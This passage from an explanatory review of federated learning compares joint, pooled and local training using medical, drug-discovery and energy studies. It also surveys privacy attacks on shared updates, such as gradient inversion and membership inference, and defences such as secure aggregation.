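The two frameworks also receive different amounts of training. Chen and colleagues run the pooled model for only 1/n as many rounds, which they say makes the training compute equal. But each federated round already uses all the parties' data once per local epoch, so the federated parties together process n times as many examples as the pooled operator, which does only as much work as one average party.

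The same analysis predicts that the best model size is smaller when many parties train together:

best federated size = (ρ / n^(γ − 1)) · best pooled size

With ρ = 2 and γ = 1.5, for example, 16 parties should use a network half as large as the best pooled one. A model size copied from pooled training may therefore be too large, so smaller ones are worth testing.

To check their predictions, Chen and colleagues trained ten image networks with 11.6 to 75.4 million parameters on 60,000 photographs. They then retrained only the last layer of each network to classify images from two other datasets. Pooled training gave the most accurate models. Federated training was already worse with five parties, and as the number of parties grew, the gap widened and the best model size shrank roughly as predicted. However, the federated data were strongly non-IID by default, so these results do not separate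 the effect of dividing the data from that of giving each party a different kind of data.

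## When does a party gain by joining, and when is it better off alone?

A party gains by joining if the joint model does better on that party's new cases than the best model the party could train alone. Parties with little data are the most likely to gain, provided the others' data resemble their own. A party with plenty of data or unusual data may do better alone. Most of the benchmark comparisons above split one dataset evenly among the parties, so they give little idea of which parties benefit.

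### Own data and everyone's data

The own-data measure tests a party's model on new examples of the kind that party sees, while the all-data measure tests it on new examples from all the parties. A hospital that uses the model only on its own patients should care mainly about the own-data measure. The all-data measure matters more to a company that wants to sell the model elsewhere, or to a hospital whose patients are likely to change.

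The two measures can give very different estimates of the gain from joining. In 2021, 20 institutions on four continents used 16,148 cases to train EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need. Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random severe case above a random milder one, so 0.5 is chance. The models that institutions trained alone averaged 0.795 on their own patients and 0.667 on all institutions' patients. The joint model averaged 0.920 on both. Joining therefore raised the AUC by about 0.13 on the own-data measure and 0.25 on the all-data measure.

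Joining can also look better on one measure and worse on another. *FedAvg for HAR* (De Luna, Peretti and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 15 people who wore motion sensors during eight activities, such as walking and lying down, and treated each person as a party. When tested on everyone's data, a pooled model had an accuracy of 0.89 and a federated one 0.81, while the models trained on one person's data scored 0.3 to 0.6. But on each person's own data, that person's model beat the pooled one. Part of this advantage may exist because the test examples came from the same recordings as the training examples.

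### An example with ten parties

Suppose ten parties each have 100 observations, and each wants to estimate the true mean of the source that its data come from. The observations vary around this mean with a variance of 1. A party that uses its own average has an expected squared error of 1/100 = 0.01. The average of all 1,000 observations has a random error of only 0.001, but it estimates the mean of the whole group. If the party's true mean lies at a distance δ from the group's, its expected squared error with the joint average is

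0.001 + δ²

Joining therefore reduces the party's error only if δ² is below 0.009, or δ is below about 0.095. At δ = 0.05, joining cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0035, but at δ = 0.2 it raises the error to 0.041. Adding more parties would hardly change the limit on δ. It would be only 0.1 even with infinitely many, because joining cannot remove more than the party's original error of 0.01.

In this example, a party always gains by joining under the all-data measure. If it uses one estimate for all ten means, the expected squared error is 0.009 + δ² larger with its own average than with the joint average. A more unusual party gains more by this measure but less by the own-data measure.

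The limit also depends on how much data the party has. Let n be its number of observations, M the number that the others have together, and d the distance between its true mean and the others'. Joining pays if

d² < 1/n + 1/M

When the others have 900 observations, a party with 100 gains by joining only if the distance d is below 0.105. This is the same limit as before, because the party's own data pull the group mean slightly toward it. The limit rises to 0.32 for a party with only ten observations and falls to 0.035 for one with 10,000.

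A party near the limit can't tell from the averages whether joining would help. The right-hand side of the formula is also the variance of the difference between the party's observed average and the others'. So joining helps only if the true difference is smaller than one standard error. A standard significance test would rarely detect a difference that small, so joining may do harm even when the difference isn't significant.

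### The general theory

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a similar result for a broad class of models. Let m be the number of parties and N their total number of examples. R² is the average squared distance between each party's best parameters and the average of these parameters over all parties. Apart from constant factors, the expected extra loss is at most

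1/N + R² with federated averaging, and m/N with local training.

In the ten-party example, m/N is 0.01, which is also the error of a party's own average. Joint training has the better guarantee if R² is below roughly m/N; otherwise local training does. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no other method can beat the better of the two by more than a constant factor.

The proofs assume smooth, strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. The claim about other methods also assumes that the parties are similar in size. Constant factors matter in practice, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn against concluding that one of the two simple methods is always good enough.

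A party can follow their practical advice without knowing R² by training both alone and jointly, comparing the two models on held-out data and using the better one. Each party should do this for itself, because one member can do badly even when the average is good. Hospital A from the earlier example has a fifth of the scans. If the average extra loss, weighted by scans, is 0.02, hospital A's could be as high as 0.1 while the other two have none.

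### Real collaborations

Real deployments are much rarer than simulations, as *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) notes. One of the largest is the Federated Tumor Segmentation project (FeTS). *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes how 71 sites on six continents used scans of 6,314 patients to train a network to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer. They started from a public model trained on 231 patients.

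The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two. Compared with the public model, joint training improved the score by 16 to 33% on held-out patients from the participating sites, depending on the part of the tumour, and by 15 to 27% at six sites that took no part in the training. These figures don't show how much a site gained over training alone.

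Most of the improvement also came early. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites, was much better than the public model on scans from outside sites. Doubling the number of sites and more than doubling the number of patients brought no significant further improvement on those scans.

Drug companies have large datasets of their own, and their gains from joining have been smaller. In MELLODDY, ten of them trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the training data at more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements on over 21 million compounds. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that every company improved its own models.

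According to the review, joining closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score for models that sort compounds into classes, and 2% for models that predict a number. A classifier that scored 0.70 alone would reach 0.712 by joining. A measure of how many compounds the models could handle with confidence rose by a median of 12%. These gains are modest but may still be worthwhile for a company that spends heavily on each new measurement.

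Some newer projects are still testing whether joining helps. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reported in April 2026 that five companies were running a pilot called FAITE for biologic drugs, such as antibodies. Companies measure these drugs under different conditions and in different formats, which makes joint training harder. In an arrangement called TuneLab, the drug company Eli Lilly lets others use some of its models and in return trains the models on their data.

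Hospitals have more reason to join when a disease is rare. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, argues that even common cancers are becoming collections of rare ones as doctors divide them by genetic profile. Even a large hospital can therefore have few patients with a particular disease.

### Small and large parties

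*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how a party's size affects what it gains by joining. It compared local and joint models on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. With a small neural network, joining raised the AUC by an average of 0.060. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.351, while the two largest did slightly better alone.

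The estimates for single hospitals are very uncertain. The smallest hospital set aside a fifth of its data for testing, or about 17 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain ran from 0.06 to 0.62. For most hospitals, the interval included zero.

With logistic regression, a much simpler model, the average gain was only 0.002. Wichmann and colleagues attribute this to the limits of averaging linear models. Another likely reason is that a hospital needs fewer patients to train logistic regression, which has 23 parameters here, compared with roughly 700 in the neural network. A small hospital should therefore compare the joint network with the best simple model it could train alone, because comparing it only with a local copy of the same network may exaggerate the gain.

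A small hospital could also borrow a model from a larger one. For sites with small datasets, EXAM's joint model did better than models from five larger sites in the Boston area.

In *FedRSPO+*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Wang (2026) varied the amount of data used to train networks that predict hourly electricity prices in 19 zones of an American power grid, so that a customer could buy power in the cheapest hours. They measured regret, which is how much more the customer paid than with perfect foresight. With about six months of data per zone, the average regret was $61.5 for training alone and $60.7 for joint training followed by local tuning, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

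They then left out one zone at a time and gave it only limited data of its own. With three days of data, a zone had an average regret of $168 if it trained alone and $74 if it used the other 18 zones' model. With 60 days, the figures were $154 and $74, and 18 of the 19 zones still did better with the others' model. The large drop between two and six months of local data may be seasonal, since two months cover little of the year's variation in prices. The left-out zones took no part in the joint training, so the experiment measures the value of receiving a model without contributing to it.

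### Negative transfer

Joining can also leave a party with a worse model than it could have trained alone, which is called negative transfer. The clearest case in the Brazilian study was a state hospital in Luziânia, where the joint neural network's AUC was 0.088 lower than the local one's (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.153). Wichmann and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between this hospital's data and the others'.

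A joint random forest was more dependable and had a positive average gain at 16 of the 21 hospitals. Each hospital built decision trees on its own data, and the server combined the trees into one forest without averaging any parameters. This way, one unusual hospital has less effect on the joint forest.

The type of model also mattered in the breast cancer study *Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare*, whose five centres differed in size, death rate and length of follow-up. The score is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died first. These are averages over tests on each centre's own patients:

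| Model | Alone | Joint | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv, a neural network | 0.618 | 0.727 | 0.707 |
| Cox model, a standard statistical method | 0.598 | 0.611 | 0.732 |
| Random survival forest | 0.687 | 0.724 | 0.746 |

Centres that trained a forest alone did better on average than centres that jointly trained a Cox model. The Cox model probably gained so little from joint training because its loss compares each patient who died with all those still under observation at that time. Joint training can make these comparisons only within each centre, whereas pooled training can also make them across centres.

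The averages also hide differences between centres, since joint training did not beat local training for every centre and measure. One of the five centres had only nine deaths among its 162 patients, so its scores are very imprecise.

When parties' data differ enough, training alone can beat pooling. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues simulated 20 parties that predict the value of items and then choose which to pack into a knapsack of limited capacity. They compared SPO+, an established loss function that penalizes bad decisions, with RSPO+, their own smoother version. The table gives the average regret in percent, so lower is better. A data difference of 0 means all parties' data follow the same distribution, and 1 is the largest difference tested.

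| Loss | Data difference | Alone | Pooled | Joint | Joint, then tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 0 | 2.42 | 0.32 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| SPO+ | 0.5 | 2.93 | 3.49 | 14.1 | 6.9 |
| SPO+ | 1 | 2.47 | 6.97 | 17.7 | 6.9 |
| RSPO+ | 0 | 9.74 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| RSPO+ | 0.5 | 6.93 | 4.12 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| RSPO+ | 1 | 4.15 | 7.42 | 9.3 | 3.4 |

With SPO+, training alone beat pooling in every tested setting where the parties' data distributions differed, including those where their goals and constraints also differed. With RSPO+, pooling was still better at a distribution difference of 0.5, so the result depends partly on the loss function. Where pooling did worse, the likely cause is that a single model can't fit all the parties at once, as in the example of the ten means.

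At the largest difference, joining and then tuning cut the regret of a party using RSPO+ from 4.15 to 3.4, but training alone with SPO+ gave a lower regret of 2.47.

A joint model can perform poorly even when the parties' data are compatible. In the electricity experiment, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also tried an ordinary loss that penalizes only errors in the predicted prices. The regret was $175 with joint training and $164 for training alone, but only $70 with pooled data. The zones could clearly benefit from one another's data, but this form of joint training failed to produce that benefit. In practice, parties can't pool their data to make this comparison, so they may need to try several training methods before concluding that they are better off alone.

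### Personalization

Instead of choosing between the joint model and its own, a party can use personalization, which adapts the joint model to that party. The simplest way is to train the joint model further on the party's data. The model stays close to the joint one for the first few steps, but after many it has usually moved closer to what the party would have trained alone.

In the example of the ten means, a party can do something similar by mixing its own average with that of the other nine. The table shows the expected squared errors if it chooses the best possible weights:

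| Distance δ from the group mean | Own average | Joint average | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| 0.095 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0410 | 0.0083 |

Mixing helps most near the limit, where the other two methods are equally good. In this example, it can at most halve the error of the better one. That agrees with the theorem of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, which ignores constant factors such as two. The party would have to know how far it is from the others to find the best weights, but in practice it can try several and compare them on held-out data.

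Chen, Zheng and colleagues also analysed a version of FedProx in which each party keeps its own model but is penalised for moving away from a common one. With no penalty, this is local training, while a very large penalty forces all the parties to use the same model. For penalties in between, their guarantee is weaker than the best possible one, but they suspect this is due to their proof rather than the method.

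Local tuning clearly helped in the knapsack experiment, reducing the joint RSPO+ model's regret from 9.3% to 3.4% when the parties' data differed most. *FedRSPO+* also reports results for an earlier method that mixes each party's local model with the joint one according to their performance on held-out data. That method's regret matches that of local SPO+ training in all three settings where both figures are available. The method therefore seems to have given the joint model almost no weight, which amounts to not joining.

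Tuning usually reduces accuracy on other parties' data. In the activity-recognition study, the tuned models scored above 0.8 on their owners' data but only 0.55 to 0.7 on everyone's, where the joint model scored 0.81 before tuning. De Luna and colleagues argue that people benefit from joining because the tuned models did better on their owners' data than purely local models did on everyone's. This compares scores on different data. The tuned models also did better than the local ones on everyone's data, but neither comparison shows that joining improved anyone's model on their own data.

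De Luna and colleagues also removed one activity from each person's data and later tested the models on that activity. A local model could never recognize it. The joint model could, and for all 15 people it recognized the activity better before tuning than after. The researchers suggest using the untuned model to screen for unusual cases. A hospital could likewise keep both versions, so that it doesn't lose the ability to recognize a disease it rarely sees when it tunes the model on its usual patients.

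### Starting from a public model

A public pretrained model already makes a small dataset less of a handicap, so joining should add less when one is available. Suppose that a party in the ten-party example also has a public estimate of its mean with an expected squared error of 0.0025, and that the errors are independent. The party can reduce its error from 0.01 to 0.002 without joining by weighting the public estimate 80% and its own average 20%. If all the parties have the same mean, joining and also using the public estimate would reduce the error to about 0.0007. Joining then reduces the error by about 0.0013, compared with 0.009 without the public estimate.

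FeTS provides some evidence of this effect. The four largest sites, which had more than 200 patients each, also trained their own models, starting from the public one. On scans from outside sites, the joint model of all 71 sites was not significantly better than a combination of these four models. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, but this result only weakly supports that conclusion.

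The result is not clear evidence against joining either. The test used the four models as a group, so it does not show how well a single site would have done, and it included no small sites. The sites also did not train models from random parameters for comparison, so the test does not show how much the public model contributed. The result does suggest that a few large sites could get much of the benefit by exchanging finished models once.

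Joining still helped in a more recent project. Apheris' *Federated Learning* describes how five drug companies jointly tuned OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. The joint version predicted how molecules fit together better than both the public model and any single company's version, and it worked on a wider range of molecules. Apheris ran the training and has a commercial interest in this result, but comparing the joint version with single-company versions is the right way to measure the gain from joining. A plausible explanation is that the companies' confidential data cover molecules that are rare in OpenFold3's public training data.

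## What do shared updates reveal about a party's data?

A party in a collaboration doesn't share its records, but it computes every update from them, so whoever receives an update can sometimes infer information about the records. In the worst case, the receiver recovers a record exactly. In other cases, it learns only that a certain person's record is in the data, or that the data have some property the party never meant to disclose. The risk depends on the network, the batch size and who sees the updates.

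### Reading an input from a gradient

A neuron with two inputs computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where b is a constant called the bias, which training adjusts along with the weights. Let δ be the rate at which the loss E rises with z. Then

∂E/∂w₁ = δ · x₁,  ∂E/∂w₂ = δ · x₂,  ∂E/∂b = δ

Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias gradient cancels δ and leaves the input. Suppose a hospital uploads weight gradients of −0.1 and −0.35 and a bias gradient of −0.5. Without knowing the label or the weights, the server can divide to get 0.2 and 0.7, which could be the brightness of two pixels.

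If every neuron in the first layer receives the whole image, one neuron's gradients can be enough to recover it, however many layers follow. The ratio of each weight's gradient to the bias's gradient gives the value of one pixel. Phong and colleagues based their warning about the server in Shokri and Shmatikov's scheme on this ratio.

Averaging gradients over a batch makes individual inputs harder to recover. Suppose the batch also contains the input (0.8, 0.1), with δ = −0.25. The average gradients are now −0.15 and −0.1875 for the weights and −0.375 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (0.4, 0.5), which matches neither input. But the gradients of different neurons in a layer mix the inputs in different proportions, so an attacker can try to separate them. If a neuron is active for only one input in the batch, the same division still recovers that input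 exactly.

Taking several local steps before sharing an update makes individual records even harder to recover. Each step normally uses a different batch, so the total change mixes more records. The parameters also change between steps, and the server does not see the intermediate values. If every step used the same single record, this attack could still recover it, because each step would change the weights and the bias in the same ratio.

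Deeper networks are also harder to attack, because the ratio gives only the input to the layer it is computed from. In later layers, that input is processed features, which the attacker must trace back to pixels. A convolutional first layer applies the same few weights all over the image, so its gradients mix different parts of even a single image.

Text can leak more directly. Language networks usually store a separate list of parameters for each word in the vocabulary. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a batch changes only the lists for the words it contains. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore tell which words were in the batch, though not their order.

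### Reconstruction

When division does not work, an attacker can search for an input that would have produced the observed gradient. This is called gradient inversion. In the version for images, the attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient that this image would produce, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the image to bring the two closer. After thousands of repetitions, the image may resemble the original. The quantity to minimize is usually

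1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ · TV(x)

where x is the guessed image, g(x) its gradient and g* the observed gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. TV(x) penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images have fewer of these than noise, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The attacker needs one party's update and the parameters that party started from. An ordinary federated server has both. The first demonstrations, in 2019, used small, simple networks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists later extensions to large batches, several rounds and text.

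In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on modern image networks to find out how well it works under realistic conditions. They made the attack easier by revealing the labels and having the party take only one local step. The ResNet-18 tests used batches of 16 small photos, and the others used single images except where noted in the table.

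| Network | Condition | Recognizable result? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalization before each convolution | Ordinary training | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalization after each convolution | Ordinary training | No |
| ResNet-18, normalization after each convolution | Fixed normalization | Yes |
| Swin-T, larger photos | One image | Partly |
| Swin-T, larger photos | Two images | No |
| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, larger photos | One image | No |
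| Three object detectors | Ordinary training | No |

Normalization rescales the values inside a network. In ordinary training, ResNet-18 normalizes with the average and spread of the current batch, which makes the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way. Fixing the average and spread made the attack easier. Image size also mattered. When the researchers adapted SwinV2-T to small photos, they could reconstruct the photos accurately.

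Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable with modern image networks in their standard settings. They report that three 2025 reviews, including *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reached similar conclusions. These results are good evidence that the danger for large networks is smaller than early demonstrations suggested.

These results are less reassuring for hospitals. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical networks are often small, work on low-resolution images and use older designs, like the networks that proved vulnerable. Each test also used a single target. The attackers had no generative model of what the images should look like, and they could not alter the shared model to make it leak more. An earlier attack, GradViT, did use outside knowledge of what images look like, and it reconstructed larger photos from the gradients of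 vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16.

In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. In 2023, the Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patients' data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Their data were tables, so tests on photos cannot show whether the regulator was right. Networks for tables often begin with a fully connected layer, where dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradients can recover the input if the batch is very small.

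### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the data come from a cancer clinic, the answer reveals a diagnosis.

Melis and colleagues tested this on online reviews of health services, split evenly between two parties that trained a joint model to predict each review's score. One party subtracted its own contribution from the joint update to get the other's, then used the result to list the words in each of the other party's batches. If one list contained every word of a known review, the first party concluded that the review was in the other's data.

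This test never misses a review that was there, but it raises false alarms when other reviews in the batch supply the same words. The share of flagged reviews that were actually in the data fell from 92% with batches of 32 to 62% with batches of 512. In a similar test on places that people had visited, it fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000.

Other membership attacks need only a copy of the model or access to its outputs. As Allaart and colleagues explain, networks tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on new ones. The attacker therefore compares the model's confidence on the target record with a threshold.

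### Property inference

An attacker may also want to learn a property of the data that is unrelated to the joint task. Melis and colleagues gave such an attacker some examples with the property and some without it. The attacker runs both kinds through each new version of the joint model and records the gradients. It then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradients apart and applies it to the other party's updates.

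On a network that learned to recognize gender from photos of faces, this attack identified batches of photos of Black people with a perfect AUC of 1.0, even though this property had almost no correlation with gender in the data (−0.005). For eyeglasses, the AUC was 0.94. The attack probably works because the network's lower layers learn general features of faces, which separate the photos in many ways that the task does not require.

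The attack could also detect whether a batch included photos of a particular person. On another face dataset, its AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested, even when only half the photos in a batch showed that person. The attacker could also tell when a person's photos entered and left the training data by following the updates over time.

These experiments made the attack easier than it would often be in practice. They involved only two parties, and half of the target's batches contained the property, usually in every example. The signal should be weaker if the property occurs in a few examples scattered over many batches, or if the attacker sees only the sum of many parties' updates. The attacker also needs suitable labelled examples of its own.

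### Generating another party's data

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz showed in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) how a participant can produce new samples that resemble another party's data without seeing that party's individual updates. Suppose that the victim has images of the digit 3 and the attacker has none. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker downloads the joint model and trains a second network, a generator, to produce images that the model classifies as 3s.
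2. It gives these images a false label, trains its copy of the joint model on them and uploads the result.
3. The joint model now has more trouble recognizing 3s, so the victim's next updates teach it finer details of real ones.
4. The attacker downloads the improved model and uses it to make the generator's images more realistic.

The attacker must take part in many rounds and know which labels the others use. It deliberately mislabels its images, so it is not merely curious. It obtains typical examples of a class, which need not match any real record. Such an example can identify someone if the class is that person's face, but if the class is "tumour", the images may show little more than what tumours generally look like.

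### Who sees what

All these attacks depend on what the attacker can observe, which differs between the frameworks:

| Framework | What the operator or server sees | What another party sees |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | There is none | Nothing |
| Centralized | All the raw data, unless the parties protect them | At most the finished model |
| Distributed | Each party's update | The combined model after each round |
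| Decentralized | There is none | Its neighbours' updates, which also carry traces of other parties' data |

In distributed training, a party can compare two successive joint models and subtract its own contribution. In a group of two, the result is the other party's update, as in the experiments of Melis and colleagues. With three hospitals, A learns only a weighted sum of B's and C's updates. Any one party's contribution becomes harder to identify as the group grows.

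Some systems without a fixed server expose more than the table shows. In ModelChain, any member can compare the model before and after a hospital's turn to see exactly what that hospital changed. In Swarm Learning, each member can see the others' updates during its turn as leader.

### Does removing the server improve privacy?

Supporters of decentralized training argue that it improves privacy because no single machine receives everyone's updates. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argue in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that it makes privacy worse by giving ordinary participants the powers of a server.

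One reason is that information spreads slowly. If five parties form a chain and average equally with their neighbours, an update from the fifth has a weight of only 1/54 when it reaches the first. So until the models agree, each one mainly reflects the data of its owner and nearby parties. Pasquini and colleagues found that neighbours' models leaked more under membership attacks than a server's combined model did, in networks that included a grid of 36 parties. The difference disappeared as the models converged, and giving each party more neighbours also reduced the leakage.

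However, more neighbours create a different problem. In each round, a party averages its model with its neighbours' models, takes a local step and sends the result. A neighbour that also receives models from all the victim's other neighbours can calculate that average and use it to work out the victim's gradient. Suppose that the victim, the attacker and a third party sent parameter values of 3, 6 and 9 in the last round, which average to 6. If the victim now sends 5.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, its gradient was (6 − 5.8)/0.1 = 2. The attacker can then try gradient inversion, as a server would. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed small photos from a batch of 16 this way.

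A party can learn another party's data even if the two never communicate directly. In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) treat every message as an equation whose unknowns are the parties' private values. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 2, 5 and 11 and want to average them, but A and C can communicate only with B. B first sends A its own value, 5, and then the average of all three values, 6. A can now calculate C's value as 3 · 6 − 2 − 5 = 11.

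Training is harder to attack than averaging because the gradients change in every round, which adds new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues address this by assuming that the gradients stay similar from one round to the next. They found that a single attacker could often reconstruct the data of many others, some of them several links away. The attacker has to know the network and its averaging weights, which members of a small hospital group probably would.

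Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion from Pasquini and colleagues. They measured how much an attacker's observations reveal about each party's gradient, averaged over the parties. A curious server sees every gradient, while a curious peer sees only those of its neighbours. Average leakage is therefore lower without a server, or the same if every party is connected to every other. Gradient inversion with ten parties gave a similar ranking.

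The two groups compare different attackers. Pasquini and colleagues focus mainly on a curious participant, who sees more in a decentralized system than in one with an honest server. Ji and colleagues assume that the server is curious. A calculation for 36 parties shows why this difference matters. It counts only direct observation, and the last column assumes that each machine, including the server, independently has a 5% chance of being curious.

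| Network | Machines that receive a given party's updates | Share of the other parties each one observes | Chance that a curious machine sees a given party's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| Ring | 2 | 6% | 10% |
| Grid with four neighbours each | 4 | 11% | 19% |
| Everyone to everyone | 35 | 100% | 83% |

Removing the server limits what any one curious machine can see, but lets more machines see other parties' updates. In this example, a ring exposes fewer parties on average than a server does only if the server has more than about a 10% chance of being curious.

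Ji and colleagues also object that Pasquini and colleagues relied on one type of membership attack, and show that two such attacks can give inconsistent results. This is a reasonable criticism of the experiments, but it does not affect the calculation that recovers a neighbour's gradient. Ji and colleagues' formula is also incomplete because it counts only gradients that arrive directly from neighbours, and El Mrini and colleagues showed that later messages can reveal others.

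How much shared updates reveal also depends on the training method. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) analyses methods in which an observer learns sums of gradients and how they change between rounds, instead of each party's gradient. Without a server, these methods leaked about as much as server-based training for simple models and less for deep networks.

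*Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat et al., 2024) found that mixing the parties' models more thoroughly reduces membership leakage. Changing neighbours during training clearly helped in sparse networks, such as those with two neighbours per party, but made little difference in dense ones. Non-IID data increased the leakage. The attacker in the study could see every party's model and chose its threshold using the victims' real data, so the results show worst-case leakage. They do not show how much privacy parties gain when an attacker sees only a few neighbours' models. Changing neighbours could reduce that gain, because the attacker would receive models directly from more parties over time.

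Some of the protection from mixing is mathematically guaranteed if the parties also add random noise. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, proved that with this noise, gossip averaging can match the guarantee of a trusted central aggregator if the network meets a condition the parties can check. Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024), in *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, studied systems that pass one model around the network and found better guarantees than with gossip for parties close to each other. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) found that its guarantees are difficult to obtain when neighbours are fixed.

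Pasquini and colleagues are right about fully connected networks, and about open networks where an attacker can connect to anyone. They are also right when the alternative is a server that the parties can trust, or one that sees only the sum of their updates. Ji and colleagues agree that if cryptography hides the individual updates from the server, the server-based system leaks least, because a sum over all parties reveals less about each party than a sum over a few neighbours.

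Removing the server is more likely to help in a large, sparse network where the parties distrust the available servers and can control who connects to whom. It also helps if an attacker doesn't know the whole network. Three hospitals don't gain much. If all three are connected, each sees both of the others' updates. If A and C are connected only through B, A may still be able to work out C's updates.

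### The finished model

A trained model can also leak information about its training data, whichever framework produced it. Anyone who can query the model can try a membership attack, which uses the model's confidence to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Allaart and colleagues note that an attacker may also use the model's outputs to build a copy of it and infer characteristics of the training data.

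Overfitting makes this worse, because an overfitted network responds very differently to its training records than to new ones. If Hospital A trains alone on its 200 scans, it is safe from attacks on updates. But if it then publishes an overfitted network, it may expose those patients more than a well-trained joint model would. The same applies to a joint model that a hospital tunes heavily on its own patients and then shares.

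## What does it cost to protect the updates?

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the parties' updates without seeing any individual update. It requires extra traffic and coordination but reduces accuracy only slightly. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much one record can affect what the parties release, including the finished model. The resulting loss of accuracy ranges from less than a percentage point to nearly everything the model would have learned, depending on who adds the noise and how strong the privacy guarantee is.

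### Secure aggregation

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 7 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 + 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7 + 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | −2 − 5 | −3 |
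| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel, so the server learns the true sum, 12, and nothing else about the three updates. (That A also sends 12 is a coincidence.)

A real update needs a mask for every parameter. *DisAgg* (2026) explains how SecAgg, a 2017 protocol from Google, avoids sending these long masks. Each pair of parties agrees on a secret key, derives a short seed from it, and uses the same pseudorandom generator to expand the seed into a full-length mask. The parties also round their updates to whole numbers, which can reduce accuracy, and do arithmetic modulo a fixed number so that a large masked value does not indicate a large update. The system in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses 2³² (about 4.3 billion) as the modulus.

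Dropouts complicate the protocol. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the values from A and B add up to 15 instead of 8, because C's masks of 2 and 5 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each party splits the key it uses to generate its masks into shares and gives them to the others before the round. The server can then collect enough shares to rebuild C's key, recompute the two masks and subtract them.

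A dishonest server could abuse this procedure by falsely claiming that C has dropped out. It would then have both C's masked value and C's masks, and could calculate C's original value as −3 + 2 + 5 = 4. *FederBoost* (2020) describes a solution in which each party also adds a personal mask and gives the others shares of it. The others reveal their shares of a party's pairwise masks if it drops out, or of its personal mask if it stays. An honest party never reveals both for the same party.

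The parties must decide in advance how many dropouts to allow for. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that, in the protocols it reviews, aggregation fails if more parties drop out than planned, and the remaining parties send more than necessary if fewer do.

1,000 parties form 499,500 pairs. SecAgg+, a later version, has each party exchange masks with only a small random set of neighbours. According to *DisAgg*, this reduces the server's total workload for N parties from the order of N² to N log N. For 1,000 parties, that is roughly a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constant factors. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) notes that masking is inefficient for short lists of numbers. With 100 values, it multiplies a party's traffic by its number of neighbours. Neural networks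 have far more parameters, so this fixed overhead matters less.

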